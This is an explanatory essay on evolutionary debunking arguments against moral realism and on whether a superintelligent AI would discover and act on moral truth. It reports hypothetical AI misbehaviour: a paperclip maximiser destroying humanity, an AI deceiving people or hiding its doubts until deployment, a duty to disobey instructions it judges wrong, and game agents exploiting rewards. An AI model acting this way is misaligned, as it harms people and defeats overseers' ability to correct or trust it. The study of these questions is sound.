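The example of the abolitionists supports Shafer-Landau less than it seems to, because they could appeal to things their neighbours already believed, such as that it is cruel to take children from their parents. If evolution gave people that belief, the abolitionists used an evolved value to correct their culture. That does not show that anyone can correct the evolved values themselves.

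To settle the matter, a debunker would have to show that evolution shaped the starting points of moral thought so deeply that even the best reasoning from them would probably go wrong. A realist would have to identify some starting points that we have reason to trust, or explain how reflection can improve on bad ones. Physicists have improved on bad intuitions about how objects move, but they could use experiments to find their mistakes, and it is hard to say what could take the place of experiments in ethics.

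### May realists assume that pain is bad?

Some realists start from a moral claim that hardly anyone would dispute. David Enoch assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favoured creatures that did what helped them survive, and one efficient way to motivate such behaviour was a belief that it was good. If survival is good, such beliefs will tend to be true. Knut Skarsaune gives a similar explanation that starts from the claim that pleasure is good and pain is bad.

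Philosophers call these third-factor accounts because a third thing, such as survival, links natural selection to moral truth. They offer a way out of Street's dilemma because, on these accounts, it is no accident that our moral beliefs match the truth, even if selection did not favour moral insight as such.

Shafer-Landau thinks that whether a realist may assume survival is good depends on what they have concluded about the Darwinian Argument. A realist who is convinced by it has lost the warrant for their moral beliefs and cannot use those beliefs to regain it, but one who has seen the argument fail may use their moral beliefs freely. The case is harder for someone who finds the argument plausible but does not know whether it works.

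If someone spins you round until you are dizzy and then asks you to point west, it may seem to you that west is on your left. That belief cannot restore your confidence in your sense of direction, because it comes from the sense you doubt. A familiar landmark would help, but if D3 is true, morality has no equivalent. Shafer-Landau therefore agrees with the debunkers that people who are unsure about debunking are not entitled to use a third-factor account to reassure themselves.

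This large concession means that third-factor accounts cannot persuade anyone who is undecided. They can only explain, once the case for debunking has failed on other grounds, how evolution could have led us to some moral truths. FitzPatrick will not rely on them alone either, because he thinks realism probably cannot survive if moral truths play no part in explaining our moral beliefs.

Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, argues that a ban on moral assumptions would block the debunkers' argument too. They need to claim that the adaptive moral beliefs differ from the true ones, whereas the adaptive beliefs about cliffs and tigers are the true ones. But we cannot say this without knowing something about what morality requires, just as we cannot say how likely two sealed boxes are to hold different things if we know nothing about what is in them. So either we may assume some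 moral claims, and can use them to correct our mistakes, or we may not, and have no reason to think we are making any.

Koon told the story about Pete and the defective metronome in reply to this objection. He also has cases about morality itself. In one, a boy is born unable to respond to moral considerations. He hears the word "morality" for the first time on television and asks his mother whether he is a good judge of it. When she says no, he has strong evidence that he should not trust his moral judgments, even though he has no idea what morality is.

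The boy's mother presumably knows something about morality, so this case may not worry Vavova much. Koon gives another case, which doesn't require anyone to know anything about morality. In it, we discover that aliens implanted all our moral instincts at birth to make us docile slaves and consumers. If obedience to aliens is the highest good, as it could turn out to be, the aliens have made us better judges of morality. Koon thinks we can distrust our instincts without ruling out that possibility, as long as we don't give it much more weight than any other specific view of what morality requires.

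That last step can be questioned, because giving very different moralities similar weight already assumes something about how likely each is to be true, and Brosnan argued that debunkers are not entitled to assume that. Even so, nearly everyone would lose confidence in their moral beliefs on learning about the aliens. Anyone who relies on Vavova's dilemma has to explain why learning about evolution should be different.

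Klenk (2017), in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, sets out and criticises another defence of third-factor accounts, by Andrew Moon. Moon imagines a pill that ruins the thinking of 95% of the people who take it. Before you take it, a scientist you know to be trustworthy tells you that you are among the 5% who are immune. Moon argues that, as long as you keep this in mind, you never gain a reason to doubt yourself. Perhaps realists can use the belief that survival is good in the same way, to stop the doubt from arising, though Moon says he does not know whether they can.

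Klenk thinks they cannot. A person who was not immune might have an equally vivid false memory of talking to the scientist. Even if Moon is right about the pill, the case differs from evolution, because the scientist had not taken the pill and you spoke to him before you took it. If evolution made moral judgment unreliable, it did so for everyone, and none of us formed our moral beliefs before it happened. A pill that affected only colour vision would be less of a problem, because you could still trust your memory of what the scientist said. Klenk concludes that realists need a source of information that does not depend on moral judgment but still indicates whether moral judgment is reliable. He doubts that evolutionary biology can be this source, since moral beliefs could have been just as adaptive if they were false.

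### A faculty we already trust

Shafer-Landau tentatively suggests meeting this kind of demand with what he calls the formal strategy, which is to show that the suspect faculty is the same as one we already trust, or a kind of it. We usually check a faculty against the beliefs it produces that we are surest of, or compare its results with another faculty's. Someone who is unsure about debunking can do neither with morality, because the first method relies on the moral beliefs in doubt and non-moral beliefs cannot establish moral ones.

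For example, we know without checking that nothing can be red all over and green all over at the same time. If the mental operations behind this knowledge also produce some of our moral beliefs, we have a reason to trust those beliefs without assuming that any of them are true. Our moral faculties would then have independent support, so D3 would be false.

At best, this would cover moral beliefs that do not rest on observation. Shafer-Landau also admits that philosophers have yet to explain what makes something one faculty rather than two. McKay does not object to reasoning itself, but he thinks selection favoured accurate starting points in arithmetic and not in ethics. If he is right, the same faculty could be reliable in arithmetic and unreliable in ethics. A realist would have to show that the trusted faculty supplies our moral starting points as well as the reasoning we do from them.

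In *Trusting Moral Intuitions* (2020), Shafer-Landau, Bengson and Cuneo propose a general criterion for trustworthy mental states that emphasises their social dimensions, and argue that moral intuitions meet it. A debunker could reply, drawing on McKay's doubts about culture, that people may come to share a moral intuition for reasons unrelated to its truth.

### Who has to prove what

Shafer-Landau thinks realists need only show that debunkers have not established that selection probably made our moral faculties unreliable, without having to show that it probably made them reliable. Many moral beliefs start out with strong presumptive warrant because they seem plausible in themselves, are shared across many times and cultures, support one another, and survive long reflection. In his view, the Darwinian Argument can take this warrant away only if we have extremely high confidence in each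 of its premises. He thinks we do not, since D3 and D5 are uncertain and the arguments for D1 fall short. We therefore keep this warrant and may use third-factor accounts to explain why our moral beliefs are reliable.

Shafer-Landau is right that debunkers have to give us a reason for doubt, and Vavova agrees. But extremely high confidence is too much to ask. Leia cannot be confident that she took the drug, yet she should not carry on as if nothing had happened. The dizzy person has no proof that their sense of direction has failed, but being unsure is enough to make them stop relying on it. The burden of proof therefore protects realists who have good answers to the arguments for D1, including Koon's improved versions, much more than it protects realists who can say only that nobody knows how morality evolved.

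## Would a superintelligent agent find moral truth and act on it?

If human beings can know moral truths despite their evolutionary history, we might expect a far more intelligent agent to know more of them. Some people also hope that it would act on what it knew, so that a superintelligent AI would be moral whether or not anyone had made it so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks we cannot count on this. According to his orthogonality thesis, an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, a goal it pursues for its own sake. In his best-known example, a superintelligent machine's only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns everything, including us, into paperclips.

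Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at achieving goals, whatever they are. A machine that was very good at making paperclips would be just as dangerous if we defined the word to exclude anything with absurd goals.

### What it would take for moral truth to stop the machine

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) lists three conditions that must hold for morality to stop the paperclip machine: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them makes the agent act accordingly. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, he calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it holds but does not rule it out. The blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) had already described a similar objection to Bostrom: if some true beliefs necessarily motivate whoever holds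 them, and more intelligent agents have more true beliefs, then a superintelligence could not have just any goals.

Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* examines a version of the argument that relies on motivational internalism, the view that whoever sincerely judges an act to be right is necessarily motivated, at least somewhat, to do it. Some motivation is not enough to stop the machine, since a strong desire for paperclips could outweigh a weak desire to do right. Dung points out that many internalists think other motives can defeat moral motivation, and that many limit their claim to people who are rational or psychologically normal.

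The argument depends on both moral realism and internalism. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned toward moral realism. Only 41% leaned toward internalism, while 45% leaned against it. Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism.

Shafer-Landau's 2012 paper bears only on the premise that moral truths are knowable. It does not discuss AI, and neither Häggström nor Dung draws on it, so its relevance to the orthogonality thesis is an inference. Shafer-Landau argues that evolution does not undermine the warrant that many human moral beliefs already have. A superintelligence might have no moral beliefs, and he does not try to show that such an agent would acquire them.

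Shafer-Landau tentatively suggests that we know basic moral principles a priori, as we know arithmetic. This comes closer to supporting the argument, because if he is right, a machine that is very good at mathematics might discover those principles too.

The moral fixed points might also help, since a machine that understood the concept of wrongness would have to accept them. But the machine might not use that concept to decide what to do, just as an atheist can know what counts as blasphemy without caring whether anyone commits it.

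### Would better reasoning lead to the same morality?

The blogger omnizoid, who also writes as Bentham's Bulldog, makes a bolder case in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023). Humans evolved to reproduce, but we also evolved a general ability to reason, which people have used to overcome some of their evolved attitudes, such as condemning things because they are disgusting. Omnizoid argues that an AI that reasons well about everything else should be able to do the same. Such an AI would also need to know a lot of mathematics to take over the world, and omnizoid asks why, if it can discover non-natural facts about numbers, it could not also discover non-natural facts about morality.

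Omnizoid does not think it proves much that we can easily imagine a superintelligence that cares only about paperclips, because we can also imagine a brilliant reasoner who rejects the theory of evolution. We would still expect a superintelligence to accept evolution. Omnizoid concludes that the orthogonality thesis has about a 50% chance of being true.

One of the post's main examples comes from Derek Parfit. A man cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he never cares about what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, even though he knows he will mind the agony when Tuesday comes. omnizoid thinks that a fully rational person would give up this indifference, and that a superintelligence would likewise see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. But the man already cares about pain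 on other days, so he can see what is wrong with his indifference by thinking about the rest of his life. The paperclip machine's goal may be pointless, but it does not conflict with any other goal the machine has.

Shafer-Landau's claim that reflection can correct for evolution depends on our having some sound starting points. The argument for convergence requires the stronger claim that reflection leads agents to the same moral truths from very different starting points, including ones with no concern for anybody. Human moral progress cannot show this, because the people who made it already felt pain, loved their children and had some sympathy for others. McKay's worry about bad starting points is more serious for a machine, because its starting points could be much stranger than ours.

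A reader of the post compared moral assumptions to Euclid's parallel postulate, which people took for granted until mathematicians found consistent geometries without it. Perhaps another intelligent being could reason flawlessly from different moral axioms. A realist can correctly reply that a consistent morality may still be false. But then an agent needs more than consistency to find the right one, and omnizoid does not explain what else would guide it.

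The philosopher Peter Railton has a different reason to expect intelligence and morality to go together. As Dung reports, Railton thinks the abilities to respond to evidence and to moral considerations may develop together, partly because psychopaths seem to have cognitive as well as moral deficits. If so, builders might find it hard to leave moral abilities out of a highly intelligent machine without damaging its intelligence. Railton does not claim that every superintelligence would have to be moral.

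### Knowing what is right without caring

Dung can accept much of this, because the orthogonality thesis is about goals, not moral understanding. A superintelligence might be better than any philosopher at saying what people ought to do, without wanting to do any of it.

Häggström explains why such a machine would usually keep its goal. Suppose it wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead of making paperclips. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. Changing goals would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it does not change. But the machine would have a good reason to change if, for example, a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the machine took up conservation.

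The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a machine whose only final goal was to make paperclips could not rise above its narrow outlook and recognise that another goal was worthier. Häggström replied that a machine that did this would never have had paperclips as its only final goal. He later conceded that this answer was somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent's final goals can stay fixed whatever it learns about morality. Häggström has shown that wanting paperclips gives the machine no reason to change its goal, but someone who thinks that moral knowledge can motivate by itself will say that the machine could change without such a reason.

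People do sometimes change their deepest goals. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as the desire for food, which we never revise. This is not very convincing, since people on hunger strike override that drive for a cause. His better reply is that humans and AI systems are very different, so intelligence might influence our final goals without influencing theirs.

Dung then argues that even the strongest form of internalism would not make a superintelligence safe. Suppose a professor of moral philosophy gives excellent ethical advice but has no inclination to follow it. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist. They deny only that she sincerely judges anything to be right or wrong, perhaps because she uses "wrong" to mean what other people call wrong. They could likewise deny that a machine made a genuine moral judgment if it declared that killing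 is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, but this would not make the machine any less dangerous.

Defenders of the three-premise argument could answer that a machine that really knew the moral truth would be making genuine judgments, and so would have some motivation to act on them. The argument would still be valid, but its premise about knowledge would be much harder to defend, because they would have to show that intelligence is enough for a kind of moral knowledge that only agents capable of caring can have. *The Domain of Orthogonality* quotes a similar point from Bostrom, that an agent might be flawless at choosing means to its ends and yet lack some faculty it needs to understand moral facts fully.

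Shafer-Landau's own view of motivation does not guarantee that an agent who finds moral truth will act on it. In *Moral Realism: A Defence* (2003), he rejects the Humean theory that beliefs can motivate us only with the help of a separate desire. He thinks a moral belief can motivate someone by itself but may fail to, for instance when the person is exhausted or severely depressed, so he also rejects motivational internalism. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett cite his work for a stronger view than he defends, that anyone aware of a moral reason is necessarily motivated by it. Rejecting the Humean theory does not refute Bostrom's orthogonality thesis either. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* reports that Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if the Humean theory is false.

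Shafer-Landau thinks that moral duties give people reasons to act whatever they want. The essences described in *The Moral Universe* could explain why the same moral truths would hold for humans and machines. If the paperclip machine is the sort of agent that can have duties, then on his view it has a strong reason to stop, and it makes a mistake if it ignores that reason. But an agent can have a reason to stop and still carry on. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, likewise thinks an AI might discover moral truths as it discovers theorems, but she stresses that an agent can recognise an obligation and still break it.

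omnizoid would reply that people ignore good reasons out of weakness of will, which a fully rational AI would not have. If being fully rational means responding correctly to every reason, this is true by definition. But then we need some argument that a superintelligence would be fully rational in this sense. An agent can be extremely good at predicting events, making plans and inventing things without obviously having to care about every reason there is. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom omnizoid quotes, finds it odd that an AI would master moral philosophy in order to deceive us and never use it to question its own goal. He accepts that this is possible, and possibility is all that the orthogonality thesis claims.

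Even an AI that knew the moral truth and acted on it might not be good for us. Häggström describes a case from Bostrom in which morality requires creating as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence might then have strong reasons to replace human beings with whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure. omnizoid accepts that we should not try to avoid this outcome if it really would be best. Sekatskaya adds that an AI with moral knowledge would have a duty to disobey us whenever our instructions were wrong.

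### Would agreement among AI systems be evidence?

If many advanced AI systems came to agree about morality, a realist might take this as a sign that reasoning leads to moral truth, but we would have to know why they agreed. If ten students learned history from the same textbook, their agreement would be little evidence that the textbook was right.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that language models absorb human values as they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, because users want answers that are factually correct and morally acceptable. It concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these systems, and that they can avoid the paperclip scenario. This gives some reason to expect humanlike values from language models, but it doesn't refute Bostrom, who claims only that other combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Agreement among the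 models is also less informative if they got their values from us, because they may have inherited our mistakes, including any that evolution caused.

Developers then train the models further, partly by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, concludes that the ethics of current systems are those of their designers. Lu thinks that an AI with its own ethics would have to work out its own moral principles, intend to act on them and revise them when it found inconsistencies. If some moral claims are universally true, such an AI might come to agree with us on some of them by reflecting. That would be more interesting than agreement that developers had trained into it, though we would still want to know how much its reflection owed to human ideas.

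Shafer-Landau can reply to debunkers that nobody has shown how far natural selection pushed humans toward particular moral beliefs. An AI could not defend its moral beliefs this way, because its developers deliberately pushed it toward some of them. It would be more like someone who knows they took Joyce's pill than someone who cannot rule out having taken it. Its beliefs might still be reliable if the developers were mostly right about morality and passed on what they knew, as good teachers do. But then its reliability would depend on ours, and its agreement with us would not be independent evidence that we are right.

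Agreement would be more impressive if several systems independently rejected something their developers had rewarded, and for the same good reasons. It would also count for more among systems that had never encountered human moral views, but such systems would be hard to build from ordinary training data, where moral views turn up almost everywhere. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, describe a similar difficulty in keeping an AI from learning about debunking arguments, because the premises are scattered across large datasets and a capable AI could probably work them out anyway.

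Dale and Saad observe that work on AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems appropriate values, had not previously discussed evolutionary debunking. They think such arguments could change an AI's values even if the arguments are unsound. An AI that took debunking seriously might ask where its own values came from and find that humans chose them. It would also know that natural selection shaped humans and that they often influence one another for reasons unrelated to truth. Dale and Saad compare such an AI to a child with a strict religious upbringing who keeps her doubts to herself until she is free to explore them. An AI that first encountered these arguments after its release might abandon values that had seemed secure in testing. If Shafer-Landau's replies are good, teaching them to an AI might help it answer bad evolutionary arguments, but they would not resolve its doubts about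 its own training.

Dale and Saad propose giving power to a group of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. They describe a test with three copies of the language model GPT-4. Developers would train one to judge acts by their effects on overall welfare, another to hold that some acts are wrong whatever their effects, and the third to defend common-sense morality. The copies would see fabricated evidence that our belief that premature death is bad has an evolutionary origin unrelated to any moral truth. They would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget. The group would pass the test if even one copy voted against killing. But three copies of one model might well share blind spots, and Dale and Saad also suggest using systems with different designs and training data.

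Existing systems provide some evidence about how intelligence and moral behaviour are related. Dung points to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns the most reward. Game-playing systems have become very good at collecting points by going round in circles instead of playing the game properly. This suggests that ability can grow without any improvement in goals. But a video game requires much less than running a company or doing science, and Dung leaves open whether developers could train such broad abilities whatever they rewarded.

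Myers and Everett cite growing evidence that more capable AI systems agree more closely with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to safety training, and say that a highly capable model without it does not show the same agreement.

In nine studies with about 3,900 participants, most of them British, Myers and Everett found that people expect more intelligent machines to be more moral. In one study, 362 people rated either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, then read about a breakthrough that made the AI or the man vastly more intelligent. Myers and Everett told participants that intelligence meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, but participants still thought the breakthrough would improve OmegaAI's and Tom's moral understanding and make them care more about fairness, helping others and avoiding harm. The expected increase in caring was about twice as large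 for the AI as for the man (effect sizes of 1.07 and 0.56, where researchers usually call 0.8 large). In another study, 365 people directly rated how much they thought such a breakthrough would change OmegaAI or Tom. On average, they expected it to make the AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous.
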